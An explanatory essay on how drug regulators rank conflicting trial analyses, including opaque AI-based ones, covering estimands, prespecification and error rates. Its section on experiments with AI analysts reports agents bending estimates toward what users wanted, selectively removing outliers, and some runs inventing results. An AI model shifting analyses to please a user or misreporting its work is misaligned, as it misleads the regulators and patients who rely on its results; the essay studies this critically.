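# When an opaque AI analysis should override a transparent one in high-stakes decisions

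## How regulators rank the analyses of a trial

Drug regulators approve or refuse a medicine largely on the results of clinical trials, and those results depend on how the data are analysed. Two methods can support different decisions from the same data. For decades nearly all the methods in use were transparent, meaning that a qualified outsider could follow and check the steps from data to result. Artificial intelligence has added opaque methods, such as neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that a computer has tuned on examples. Even experts who know a network's exact inputs and outputs cannot follow the steps between them in useful detail. Some opaque methods predict better than the standard ones, so a regulator may have to decide whether an opaque analysis should override a transparent one, that is, determine the decision even though the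 analysis that would otherwise apply supports a different one. Doctors, weather forecasters, banks and mathematicians face similar choices, but the ranking of analyses is most developed in drug regulation.

A liver trial called WAYFIND produced such a conflict in November 2025. The investigators had enrolled patients with cirrhosis from metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis (MASH), a disease in which a fatty liver becomes inflamed and scarred. According to ConsultantLive's *WAYFIND*, they randomly assigned 457 patients to a three-drug combination, parts of that combination or placebo, and looked for changes in the liver after 72 weeks. Pathologists found less scarring, without worsening of the disease, in 13.7% of patients on the full combination and 8.3% on placebo. If the drugs had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in about 23 of 100 such trials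 (p = 0.2289). When PathAI's machine-learning software analyzed the same biopsies, the figures were 21.0% and 6.0% (p = 0.0011).

An earlier trial, ATLAS, had a similar result to WAYFIND. *From Single Agents to Synergy* (Chrysavgis and Cholongitas, 2026) reports that a combination of two of the same three drugs did not beat placebo significantly on the planned measure (21% against 11%, p = 0.17) but did significantly lower a fibrosis score derived by machine learning. In *AI-based automation of enrollment criteria and endpoint assessment in clinical trials*, researchers ran a program called AIM-MASH on stored ATLAS slides and counted 27% of the combination group as improved, while the pathologist had counted 19%.

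In both trials, the AI was used to measure the outcome. The disagreement can also arise later, when two methods analyze the same recorded outcomes. Suppose a blood-pressure drug is tested in 400 patients. The trial plan specifies a regression, a standard formula that adjusts the comparison for each patient's age, weight and starting pressure. It gives a benefit of 2 millimetres of mercury, with a plausible range from 1 millimetre of harm to 5 of benefit. A neural network then predicts each patient's outcome using only information known before treatment was assigned (a prognostic score). An analyst adjusts the comparison for these predictions and gets a benefit of 3 millimetres, with a range from 0.5 to 5.5. The second analysis supports a claim of benefit but the first doesn't, so the question is which should decide.

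### The vocabulary of a trial

Most of the terms needed to describe how regulators rank a trial's analyses come from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical guidelines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published ICH's guideline on statistical principles, E9, as *E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998). ICH later added E9(R1), the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019).

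Randomisation assigns patients to the drug or placebo by chance. This tends to make the groups alike in everything that affects the outcome, including things nobody has measured, so if the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, investigators can attribute the difference to the treatment. The estimand is the exact quantity an analysis aims to estimate. In the blood-pressure trial, it might be the average difference in pressure after twelve weeks between taking the drug and taking placebo, among adults with a given diagnosis, whether or not they later add another medicine. An estimator is a method for estimating that quantity from the data. The regression and the network are both estimators, but they are alternatives to each other only if they have the same estimand.

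A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of 100 repeated trials. The ranges in the blood-pressure example are such intervals, and they give more information than the label "significant" or "not significant". In *Underpowered ≠ Inconclusive ≠ Negative ≠ Neutral*, Tanboga (2026) calls equating p > 0.05 with "no effect" the most dangerous error in trial interpretation, and classifies results by where the interval lies relative to the smallest clinically important difference.

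WAYFIND's published percentages fit groups of about 124 patients on the combination and 84 on placebo. That would mean 17 responders against 7 on the pathologists' reading, and 26 against 5 on PathAI's. A simple calculation from those counts gives intervals for the benefit over placebo of roughly −3 to 14 percentage points on the pathologists' reading and 6 to 24 on PathAI's. A true benefit of ten points is well within both. The two readings lead to opposite verdicts on the trial, but PathAI's differs by only a net nine more responders on treatment and two fewer on placebo.

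A type I error is concluding that there is an effect when there is none. Trials conventionally limit its probability to at most 5%, but that limit applies to a single analysis chosen beforehand. An analyst who runs five independent tests on a useless drug has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting at least one significant result. Five analyses of the same patients aren't independent, so the real chance would be lower than 23%, but still above 5%. A reader who sees only the significant result can't correct for the other analyses.

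The usual protection is prespecification, which means that investigators fix the question, the data handling and the method in writing before they see the outcome data. Blinding supports this. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the staff who treat and assess them know who received the drug. Until the data are unblinded, revealing which patient got which treatment, a statistician can spot problems such as an impossible value in the pooled measurements but cannot tell which way of handling them would make the drug look better. FDA therefore wants the analysis plan final before unblinding, with a formal record of both dates, though it accepts changes that come out of a review of the still-blinded data.

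### The order of priority

The primary analysis is the prespecified one on which a trial's main conclusion rests. By 1998, the FDA regarded results as confirmatory only if they came from analyses envisaged in the protocol, the trial's written plan. Researchers were to use unplanned analyses sparingly and had to keep them strictly separate in the report. E9(R1) later refined this division into three ranks.

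The main estimator, the method the protocol names for the estimand, comes first. ICH wants it described in enough detail for a third party to replicate the analysis precisely. Sensitivity analyses come next. They keep the estimand but vary the main estimator's assumptions to test whether the result holds. For example, a trial might find a benefit, but some patients dropped out and the main analysis assumed that they fared like those who stayed. A statistician can instead assume that the dropouts on the drug did one millimetre worse, then two, and so on until the conclusion changes. Reviewers then judge whether the assumption at that tipping point is believable. Any further analyses run to understand the data are supplementary and "should generally be given lower priority in assessment".

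A neural network reanalysis of a finished trial will usually belong to that last group. It could qualify as a sensitivity analysis if it targeted the same estimand and tested a stated assumption, for example that pressure rises in a straight line with age. But replacing a regression with a network changes many assumptions at once, and ICH prefers sensitivity analyses that change them in a structured way, because when several change together it is hard to tell which one caused a difference.

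The addendum also narrowed the definition of a robust result. Under the 1998 definition, a conclusion is robust if it holds up under alternative assumptions or analytic approaches, so a contrary answer from another sound method counts against it. Under E9(R1), once the estimand and main estimator are settled, regulators can focus on departures from that estimator's assumptions. Training slides from the working group behind the addendum, ICH (2021), explain that many so-called sensitivity analyses have different estimands and need not agree, and that requiring a broad range of them to agree might make it needlessly hard to show that a drug works. The narrower definition protects a positive primary result from a sceptic's reanalysis, as well as a negative one from a sponsor's.

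Similar rules apply to secondary endpoints, the other outcomes a trial measures. *Zalfermin adds no fibrosis benefit to semaglutide in phase 2 MASH trial*, a news report from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a 2026 case in which MASH resolved in 55% of patients on zalfermin and semaglutide together and in 28% on placebo. The finding still counted as exploratory because the trial had missed its primary endpoint.

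### When a condition fails

ICH "generally" ranks supplementary analyses low when three conditions are met: the sponsor and regulator have agreed on the primary estimand, the plan specifies the main estimator unambiguously, and the sensitivity analysis verifies that the estimate is reliable. Because of the word "generally", there can still be exceptions when all three are met. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), the American edition, is also a nonbinding recommendation and allows other approaches that satisfy the law.

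In a trial of the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, which ICH uses as a teaching case, the company had not stated an estimand, so it and FDA had not agreed on one. The company excluded measurements taken after patients started rescue medication, an extra drug for poorly controlled blood sugar, and replaced them with each patient's last usable value. FDA's reviewer turned to an analysis that used all the measurements, whether or not patients had taken rescue medication, and called it imperfect too, but closer to a comparison of the groups as randomised. There was no reason to give the company's primary analysis priority, because it did not estimate the effect the regulator wanted to know.

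If a trial's plan leaves the estimator ambiguous, regulators can't tell which analysis to put first. A plan that specifies only "a regression adjusting for relevant characteristics" permits dozens of regressions, and if an analyst can pick among them after unblinding, the 5% limit on false positives is no longer guaranteed. A plan that specifies only "a neural network" leaves even more choices open, including the network's size, its training data and when training stops.

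When the estimator is clear but the sensitivity analysis contradicts its result, the instruction to focus on the main estimate no longer applies. Where nobody can thoroughly investigate what wrong assumptions would do, ICH warns that the pairing of estimand and method "might not be acceptable for decision making". ICH does not name a replacement, so the failure of a primary analysis leaves the trial without a firm answer, and the best-looking supplementary analysis does not take its place. FDA took a similar approach to a related problem in 1998. It said that if chance makes the groups unequal at the start in some important respect that the plan ignored, the investigators should run an additional analysis that accounts for the imbalance. If the two analyses disagree, neither automatically takes precedence, and the investigators should discuss how the imbalance affects the conclusions.

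Anyone who wants to judge WAYFIND by the PathAI reading must therefore argue both against the pathologists' reading and for the software's. ICH also wants the trial report to state whether investigators planned each analysis in advance, added it while the trial was still blinded, or ran it post hoc (after the results were known). ConsultantLive calls the PathAI result a "further analysis" and gives no date for the decision to run it.

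### Prespecified, transparent, accurate

Regulators rank analyses by their role in the trial, and no rule places a transparent method above an opaque one. The 1998 guideline prescribes no particular statistical procedures, and on its face neither document bars a neural network from serving as the main estimator. A neural network in that role would rank above a simple difference of averages that someone thought of after unblinding. Transparency matters indirectly, because an analysis's key assumptions must be stated and tested, which is far easier when the steps are visible.

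A method can be prespecified, transparent or accurate without being the other two, but discussions of what makes an analysis trustworthy often conflate these properties. A method is prespecified if researchers fixed it in advance. It is transparent to the extent that a qualified outsider can follow and check how it reached its result, and accurate to the extent that its results are close to the truth.

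A reanalysis of AMARANTH, a trial of the Alzheimer's drug lanabecestat, was transparent but not prespecified. The trial had ended early because the drug was not helping patients' cognition. Vaghari, Mohankumar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-guided patient stratification improves outcomes and efficiency*, then applied a model they had trained on other patients. It uses three measurements, and anyone can inspect their weights: 0.51 for amyloid in the brain, 0.34 for grey matter density and 0.15 for a risk gene. The model sorted patients by how fast it expected them to decline. In the slower group, patients on the higher dose declined 46% less than those on placebo. But the researchers chose to split the patients this way after the trial had failed, and being able to read the model's weights does not limit type I error. Foster, in *When a failed trial isn't a failed drug*, reports a similar AI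 reanalysis of another failed Alzheimer's drug, solanezumab. The software defined each promising subgroup by at most four characteristics, which makes the subgroups easy to understand, but Foster still concludes that the findings need independent replication before they can support a regulatory decision.

Carrying the last value forward, as in the dapagliflozin case, is about as transparent as a method can be, since a clerk could do it by hand. But it assumes that a patient's condition stays as it was at the last usable visit, which is often false. FDA had implicitly endorsed the method in diabetes trials before its reviewer pointed to growing awareness of the method's limitations. Writing such a method into the plan fixes the choice in advance but doesn't make the method more accurate.

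An opaque analysis can also be prespecified. Developers can freeze a neural network, fixing and documenting its parameters and data processing before applying it to the study data. A third party could then rerun the analysis and get the same result, as ICH's standard of replication requires, without understanding why the network produced it. A network chosen after unblinding might also estimate the treatment effect more accurately than the planned regression, but nobody could tell from the trial alone, because a trial doesn't reveal the true effect.

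Opacity is distinct from secrecy, complexity and randomness, though people sometimes use the word more broadly. A company that publishes every parameter of its neural network has ended the secrecy, but the network is still opaque. A two-line formula can be secret and still be transparent to anyone who sees it. A statistical program may run to thousands of lines, yet a patient reviewer can work through them and say what each one does. A frozen neural network can be opaque even if it always returns the same answer to the same input. The random list that assigns patients to treatments is unpredictable by design, but FDA expects investigators to be able to reproduce it, and every step in making it is open to inspection.

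There are four competing views on which analysis should decide when a transparent and an opaque one conflict. The first is that the analysis named in advance should decide, whichever kind it is. The second is that the transparent analysis should decide unless someone shows it to be inadequate. The third is that the more accurate analysis should decide, even if nobody can explain how it works. The fourth is that opaque AI should be used only where its errors cannot bias the result, such as in predicting outcomes from information collected before treatment.

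## Checking whether two conflicting analyses answer the same question

All four views are rules for choosing between two estimates of the same quantity. Many analyses that appear to conflict estimate different quantities, so both can be right and neither should override the other. A trial of the diabetes drug semaglutide shows that this happens even with standard methods.

*Oral semaglutide versus subcutaneous liraglutide and placebo in type 2 diabetes* (Pratley, Amod and colleagues, 2019) compared semaglutide tablets with injections of a related drug, liraglutide, and with placebo in 711 patients. The main outcome was the change over 26 weeks in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. HbA1c averaged 8.0% at the start. The investigators specified two estimands in advance. The primary estimand included every patient's measurements, even if the patient had stopped the assigned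 drug or added another. On this estimand, HbA1c fell by 0.1 percentage points more with the tablets than with the injections (95% interval 0.0 to 0.3, p = 0.0645), so the investigators could not claim that the tablets were better. The secondary estimand was the effect if everyone had stayed on the assigned drug with no extra medication. The tablets' estimated advantage was then 0.2 points (0.1 to 0.3, p = 0.0056).

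The 0.1 figure suits a health service choosing which drug patients should start on, because some patients will stop or add medicines in ordinary practice too. The 0.2 figure is more useful to a patient who expects to keep taking the tablets. But the sponsor could not pick the better p-value, because the investigators had controlled type I error for the primary estimand only.

### The parts of the question

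Under E9(R1), the guideline behind the ranking of analyses, an estimand (the quantity being estimated) has four attributes. In FDA's edition, these are the treatments, the population, the variable (the outcome recorded for each patient) and the summary used to compare groups, such as a difference in averages. An analyst who changes any of them is estimating something else.

The analyst also has to decide how to handle intercurrent events, which occur after treatment starts and affect what an outcome measurement means or whether it exists. Examples are stopping the drug, adding a rescue medicine and dying. A missed appointment results in missing data and is not an intercurrent event, because the measurement would have been meaningful if someone had taken it.

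E9(R1) describes five strategies for handling intercurrent events. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with one patient. The patient scores 3 after the first month of a trial, stops treatment, and scores 5 after the second month, when the investigators measure the main outcome.

| Strategy | What enters the analysis for this patient | Effect that the analyst estimates |
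|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | 5, the recorded score | Assigning the treatment, whatever patients do afterwards |
| Hypothetical | 9, the score if the patient had continued | The treatment in a world where nobody stops |
| Composite | 0, a value the investigators chose for stopping | The treatment when stopping counts as part of the outcome |
| While on treatment | 3, the last score before stopping | The treatment for as long as patients take it |
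| Principal stratum | Nothing, because the patient is outside the population | The treatment among patients who would not stop |

Nobody observes the 9, so the analyst has to estimate it. Hypothetical and principal stratum strategies both depend on assumptions that the trial's data cannot test. If no data are missing, a randomised trial can support the other three strategies with few assumptions. But a treatment policy strategy cannot handle death, because there are no later measurements to use, and a while-on-treatment strategy can make a useless drug look helpful. If everyone's lungs get worse over time and the drug's side effects make people quit early, the drug group's readings will be taken earlier and will therefore be better.

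The principal stratum strategy is the hardest to apply in a clinic, because doctors usually can't tell in advance which patients would stop. It suits FLO-ELA, a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery. Some operations were likely to be cancelled after randomisation, and the fluid method cannot help a patient who never has surgery. The investigators therefore chose to estimate the effect among patients who would have the operation whichever method they were assigned.

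### Whose question comes first

Choosing a strategy is partly a judgement about whose decision the trial should serve. Ratitch, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Estimands in Clinical Trials*, point out that payers usually assess the costs and benefits of prescribing a drug, whereas prescribers and patients generally want to know the effect of taking it as prescribed. Composite strategies also require a judgement about how bad quitting is. In an asthma trial, investigators might assign a lung-function value of 60% (moderately abnormal) or 50% (severely abnormal) to patients who quit, and Kahan and colleagues note that each choice defines a different estimand.

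A common worry about estimand language is that its technical names can obscure the choice of which question to answer. A "hypothetical strategy", for example, can stand for a course of treatment that no doctor would follow. In *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) give the example of taking a drug continuously without ever receiving a rescue medicine. They trace such estimands to the regulator's ideal trial, in which everyone takes only the product under review. They also object that "while on treatment" describes a way of handling data without stating the estimand. They would start by writing the protocol of a trial that compares realistic treatment strategies, including dose changes and valid reasons for stopping, and take the estimand from that.

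Troxel, Gatsonis and colleagues (2026), in *Statistics in Medicine*, proposed instead that journals print only treatment policy results in the main text and move the rest to supplements. Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues (2026), in *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands*, disagree. They cite PIONEER 1, which tested semaglutide tablets against placebo. In that trial, 19.7% of the placebo group took other glucose-lowering drugs, compared with 4.0% of the group on the highest dose, so a treatment policy analysis compares semaglutide with placebo plus a fair amount of other treatment. European guidance on diabetes drugs describes the hypothetical strategy for rescue medication, so under the first proposal a primary result agreed with European regulators could end up in a supplement. Keene and colleagues, three of whom work for drug companies, want publications to report several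 estimands, each with its assumptions, because different people reasonably have different questions. Drury, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) had already defended E9(R1) against the charge that it competes with the causal-inference approach that Hernán's group favours.

The reply argues convincingly that investigators who avoid estimand language still choose a question, but make that choice harder to see. But publishing several estimands does not settle which one should decide an approval. If regulators rank them only after seeing the results, they may favour an estimand because it favours the drug. The vocabulary is also still in dispute. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* reports that the experts who updated the main guideline for reporting trials could not reach consensus on including estimands.

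### Effects within groups and across them

Two analyses can match in everything except the summary and still report very different numbers. Take an illness from which 20% of patients in one group recover without treatment, and 80% in another group of equal size. The odds of recovery are the chance of recovering divided by the chance of not recovering, so they are 0.25 and 4. Suppose a treatment triples the odds in each group, to 0.75 and 12. Converted back into percentages, the results are:

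| Patients | Recover without treatment | Recover with treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 42.9% | 3.0 |
| Group B | 80% | 92.3% | 3.0 |
| Everyone | 50% | 67.6% | 2.08 |

The odds ratio of 3.0 is a conditional effect, which compares treated and untreated patients with the same characteristics. The 2.08 is the marginal effect, which compares the whole population with treatment and the same population without it. Both are correct, and a larger trial would not make them equal. They differ because odds do not rise in proportion to risk. Differences in risk can simply be averaged, so the gains of 22.9 and 12.3 percentage points average to 17.6, which is also the gain for the whole population. FDA gives a similar example in *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023), with an odds ratio of 8.0 in each of two subgroups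 and 4.8 overall, and asks sponsors to specify in advance which kind of effect they are estimating.

A flexible AI model that accounts for each patient's group might give an odds ratio of 3.0, while a simple table of recoveries gives 2.08. The higher figure does not mean that the AI found a stronger effect. Two flexible models may not be comparable either. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (2025) warns against comparing odds ratios that condition on different sets of patient characteristics. The marginal effect has a different weakness, because it depends on the mix of patients. In an example from *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually-randomised trials* (2021), the odds ratio is 9 within each group and 5.4 overall. Recruiting the groups in different proportions changes the overall figure to 6 but leaves the 9 unchanged.

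An analyst can often remove the mismatch. For a yes-or-no outcome, the FDA describes fitting a logistic regression, a standard model for odds, and using it to predict every patient's chance of responding with the treatment and without it, regardless of which the patient received. The analyst then averages each set of predictions and compares the two averages to get a marginal effect. The analyst can do the same with a neural network's predictions, which makes the two analyses answer the same question but does not correct any bias in the predictions. For outcomes such as blood pressure, a linear regression that assumes the same benefit for everyone doesn't need this step, because its conditional and marginal effects are equal.

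An opaque model can make the estimand itself hard to understand. In *Covariate adjustment*, a talk giving personal views from inside Germany's drug regulator, Brandt (2023) presents a case in which a sponsor built a prognostic score with black-box machine learning. The benefit was clinically relevant (p = 0.01) when the analysis adjusted for the score and borderline (p = 0.08) when it did not. The sponsor argued that the adjusted figure was the effect an individual patient could expect. Brandt's general objection is that a conditional effect, such as the one a logistic regression gives, is an average over patients with the same score, so readers have to understand what the score represents. They usually can't when the score is complex, and Brandt does not currently recommend combining conditional effects with complex scores. Brandt also does not accept wanting to use such a score as a sufficient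 reason for choosing a particular estimand.

Using a different summary measure would not fully explain the difference between the two p-values in that case. *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024) notes that the conditional and marginal odds ratios both equal 1 if the treatment changes nobody's odds, so the choice between them affects the size of a benefit much more than whether there is one. The score may also have made the analysis more precise, or the sponsor may have been lucky.

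### Questions nobody wrote down

An analyst can choose an estimand without noticing. In a trial of the asthma drug dupilumab that Kahan and colleagues describe, the investigators called their analysis "intention-to-treat", which readers associate with the treatment policy strategy. But they treated measurements as missing if they were taken after a patient received rescue medicine or stopped dupilumab. Their statistical model in effect replaced those measurements with the scores patients would have had if they had continued treatment without rescue medicine, so the investigators were estimating a hypothetical effect. *Treatment switching in evidence synthesis in oncology* reports the same mistake in cancer research, where analysts stop following patients when they switch treatments and so estimate survival as if no one had switched.

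A general AI analyst, meaning a chatbot or agent that writes and runs its own code, has to make the same choices whenever a request leaves them open. Suppose a regulator gives it the data from a blood-pressure trial and asks whether the drug works. To write the code, it has to choose whether to keep patients who stopped early, how to handle readings taken after patients started another medicine, and how to summarize the results. The request doesn't specify any of this, so software defaults or common practice in the model's training data may determine the choices. Ratitch and colleagues observe that human analysts' habitual choices of method similarly used to determine the estimand implicitly.

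Hernán and colleagues compare vague medical questions to "the ultimate question" in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which a computer answers with "42". The vagueness is harder to notice when an AI analyst answers, since the answer may be a plausible benefit with a confidence interval. When several AI analysts disagree about one dataset, some of the disagreement may come from differences in the estimand, the quantity each analyst is trying to estimate.

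To detect a choice that the AI did not disclose, an outsider needs the exact request, the model version and all the code, including code for analyses that the AI ran but did not report. Code alone is a poor record. *A systematic review of endpoint definitions in late phase pulmonary tuberculosis therapeutic trials* warns that when a protocol defines outcomes loosely, the analyst's decisions may be documented only in code that investigators rarely review. The regulator should therefore also ask for a plain-language statement of the estimand, written before the AI sees the outcomes, and a file with one row per patient. Each row should give the value used in the analysis, any intercurrent event with its date, and the reason for any exclusion.

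For the patient in Kahan's example, the row would contain 5, 0, 3, an estimate or an exclusion, and from that entry a reader could work out the strategy without understanding the estimator. If the row is blank because the method fills gaps internally, as in the dupilumab trial, the analyst must also document how the method treats missing values. Readers can then tell what question an opaque method answers, unless the estimand itself depends on an opaque score.

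### Gaps that chance explains

Two sound methods with the same estimand will rarely give exactly the same number, because they use the data differently. To judge whether a gap is too large for chance, an analyst compares it with its own standard error, which is the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce. Let s₁ and s₂ be the standard errors of the two estimates, and r the correlation between them, meaning how closely they would move together if investigators repeated the trial many times. Then:

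SE² = s₁² + s₂² − 2rs₁s₂

The last term is there because both analyses use the same patients. If the treated group happens to contain unusually healthy people, both estimates will tend to be too high, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that error. With s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0.8 and r = 0.8, the sum is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard error is 0.6. The gap would then exceed about 1.2 (1.96 × 0.6) by chance in only 5 of 100 trials. An analyst who ignored the correlation would get a standard error of 1.28, accept gaps of up to 2.5 and miss real disagreements. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap misses them for the same reason.

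In the earlier blood-pressure example, the intervals imply standard errors of about 1.5 millimetres for the regression and 1.3 for the network-adjusted analysis. If r is 0.8, the standard error of the gap is about 0.9, so a gap of up to 1.8 millimetres would be unremarkable. The actual gap is 1 millimetre, so the estimates are compatible even though only one supports a claim of benefit.

Analysts can use a bootstrap to estimate the standard error of the gap without knowing r. They draw a random sample of the trial's patients, allowing repeats, run both analyses on it and record the gap. After a thousand or so draws, the spread of the recorded gaps gives the standard error. The analysts don't need to know how either method works, so the bootstrap also works for a frozen neural network. If the network learned from the trial data, they must retrain it for every draw, which is slow, and the result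 can be unreliable for very flexible models.

In WAYFIND, the liver trial, the pathologists' and the software's estimates of the benefit differed by nearly 10 percentage points. The counts that fit the published percentages imply a standard error of a little over 4 points for each estimate, so the gap is larger than chance would usually produce only if r is above roughly 0.4. The more often the two readings agreed on individual patients, the more surprising it is that their estimates differed this much.

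### An order for the checks

A regulator with two conflicting results should compare the estimands, the quantities the analyses are meant to estimate, before testing whether chance could explain the gap. That test assumes that the two estimates would agree in an infinitely large trial, and estimates of different quantities generally wouldn't. Comparing estimands depends more on good records than on understanding the methods. If the estimands differ in some feature, an analyst can rerun one analysis with that feature matched to the other and see how much of the gap remains.

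1. Check that both analyses cover the same population. In AMARANTH, the Alzheimer's trial, the reanalysis found its benefit in a subgroup, which did not contradict the drug's failure in the trial as a whole.

2. Check that they use the same outcome. If WAYFIND's protocol defined improvement as a pathologist's reading, the software measured a different variable. If the outcome was the scarring itself, both readings are imperfect measurements of it and the conflict remains.

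3. Compare the handling of intercurrent events. The company and FDA's reviewer differed on this in the dapagliflozin case. A regulator can resolve that kind of conflict only by deciding which effect matters for the approval.

4. Put both results into the same summary measure, for example the difference in recovery rates across the whole population. An odds ratio of 3.0 and one of 2.08 may then turn out to be the same finding.

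5. Compare the remaining gap with its standard error, allowing for the correlation. A gap within the range of chance gives no reason to think that either method is wrong, even if only one result is significant.

6. Look for a conflict of assumptions. One method may assume that blood pressure rises in a straight line with age while the other allows a curve, or the two may fill in missing measurements differently. At this point the regulator does need a rule for which analysis should override the other.

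## The view that the analysis named in advance should govern

One way to choose between two conflicting analyses of the same estimand is to favor the one that the investigators named before seeing the outcomes over one added afterward, even if the one they named is a neural network.

Every method is sometimes wrong by chance. When investigators commit to one method in advance, they cannot know which way it will err, and the regulator knows how often a useless drug will pass. Someone who picks a method after seeing the results of several tends to keep the errors that favour the preferred answer and drop the rest. Defenders of the rule therefore do not have to claim that the planned method is the better one. A regulator can apply the rule by checking the dates on documents, without judging whether the analyst was honest or which method came closer to the truth.

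### What a choice of analyses does to the error rate

If a useless drug undergoes two independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, both come out negative with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 9.75%. With ten such tests, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

For analyses of the same patients, the increase is smaller. If two test statistics follow normal curves with a correlation of 0.8, both are falsely positive in about 2.2% of trials. The chance that at least one is falsely positive is then 5 + 5 − 2.2 = 7.8%. The same calculation for other cases, with every pair of analyses equally correlated, gives:

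| Correlation between analyses | At least one false positive in two | At least one false positive in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9.75% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 29% |
| 0.8 | 7.8% | 17% |
| 1 (identical) | 5% | 5% |

Roughly half of these false positives would point to harm, so the chance of a false claim of benefit is about half of each figure. Correlation between the analyses lowers the error rate, but an analyst who can choose among ten closely related analyses still has more than three times the permitted rate. In *A Case Study in What Can Go Wrong*, the biostatistician Scott Emerson (2022) gives a similar result for small early trials that allow a 10% error rate. Choosing among five ways of summarising one outcome, such as the mean or the median, raises the rate to 23%, and choosing among subgroups defined by three variables raises it to 33%.

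Such increases matter because most candidate drugs do not work. Emerson supposes that one drug in ten is effective and that trials detect 80% of the effective ones. Of 1,000 drugs, 100 are then effective, and 80 of those pass. If 2.5% of the 900 ineffective drugs also pass, 78% of the passing drugs are effective. If that rate doubles to 5%, only 64% are.

A statistician who knows how many analyses there were can correct for them. For example, two tests at a 2.5% threshold have a combined error rate of at most 5%. But sometimes even an honest analyst cannot supply the number. The analyst may look at the data, then run and report one sensible analysis, without knowing how many others different data could have suggested. Statisticians call this problem the garden of forking paths.

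### Experiments with AI analysts

Time and labour limited how many ways human analysts could analyse a dataset. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) examined what happens without that limit. They gave each AI agent a dataset, a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, and let it choose everything else, including which records to exclude and which statistical model to fit. The hypotheses were that soccer referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players, that AI assistance makes programmers slower, and that people who watch more television news hold policy views closer to their declared ideology.

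The agents ran on four language models and received one of five sets of instructions. Some sets were neutral, while others described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible, or told the agent to look for support. An AI auditor then read the transcripts and rejected runs with invalid methods, invented results or missing outputs, which left 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

The surviving analyses still reached opposite conclusions. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and most confirmation-seeking instructions by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming question. The agents reached these conclusions through ordinary choices. The confirmation-seeking agents removed outliers from the programming data much more often. On the referee data, the sceptical agents more often allowed for repeated observations of the same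 player, which is a more cautious way to calculate uncertainty.

The most extreme instructions openly encouraged a search for statistically significant results, and the auditor rejected 57% of the runs that received them, compared with 21% of the sceptical runs. The 66-point gap therefore shows what a determined user could get past an auditor, and ordinary use would probably produce a smaller gap. But every agent had the same estimand, so a plan that names only the estimand does not settle the result, and it has to name the estimator as well.

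Nobody knows the true answer to Bertran's three questions, so some of the disagreement may be legitimate. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, avoided this problem by simulating data with a known effect. Their data covered five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged, and included an average price rise of 4.17% by the end. Because the rise is gradual, a sound analysis that averages over the whole post-merger period gives about 2%. One version of the request asked the model to determine the effect. The others began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" or said the user wanted to show that hospitals do not raise prices.

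Allen and Peterson collected 2,160 responses from 14 models, half of them on a copy of the data relabelled as shop revenues. Four of the strongest models, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, gave much smaller estimates when the user wanted to show no effect. The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording often changed their estimates the most. Fourteen models are weak evidence for a general law, and a model might reasonably read "I want to show" as a request to argue a case. But a regulator who received only the final report could not tell that the wording had changed the estimate.

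Results can also vary when the wording stays the same. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI “Errors”*, had one dated version of GPT-5.2 test six hypotheses about trading in European stock index futures that 164 human research teams had already tested. On five of the six, the middle 80% of the 158 AI estimates covered a narrower range than the middle 80% of the human ones. For the yearly trend in market efficiency, the range was 7.5 percentage points for the AI and 27.3 for the humans. But on the remaining hypothesis, about how clients place their orders, the AI range was 120 points and the human range was 2.5.

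Even on market efficiency, a quarter of the AI runs put the trend at −2.7% a year or lower and another quarter put it at 1.6% or higher, so the same model with the same instructions produced trends in opposite directions. Most runs also estimated the trend the same way, by adding a straight line to a model of the raw levels, whereas the human teams used several methods. Agreement among many runs of one model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

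All three experiments used models released in 2025 or earlier. Newer models may differ in how much their results vary and how far instructions can shift them. Bertran and colleagues suggest treating a result as a distribution over many defensible analyses. That would expose a cherry-picked result, but the distribution depends on the choice of model and instructions, so someone would still have to choose both before seeing the outcomes.

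### Freezing an opaque method

On this view, an opaque analysis can be the primary one if the investigators name it first and freeze it, because the statistical arithmetic doesn't depend on understanding the method. In a randomised trial, for example, a frozen neural network might turn the trial data into an estimate of benefit. A statistician can reshuffle the treatment labels, following the scheme that originally assigned the patients, and run the network on the shuffled data. After repeating this several thousand times, the statistician checks where the real estimate falls among the shuffled ones.

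If the drug changes nobody's outcome, the real labels are equivalent to another random shuffle, and the real estimate will be among the most extreme 5% only 5% of the time. This holds for any network, provided that nobody chose or altered it after seeing the real result. The test controls type I error but does not show that the network estimated the size of the benefit correctly.

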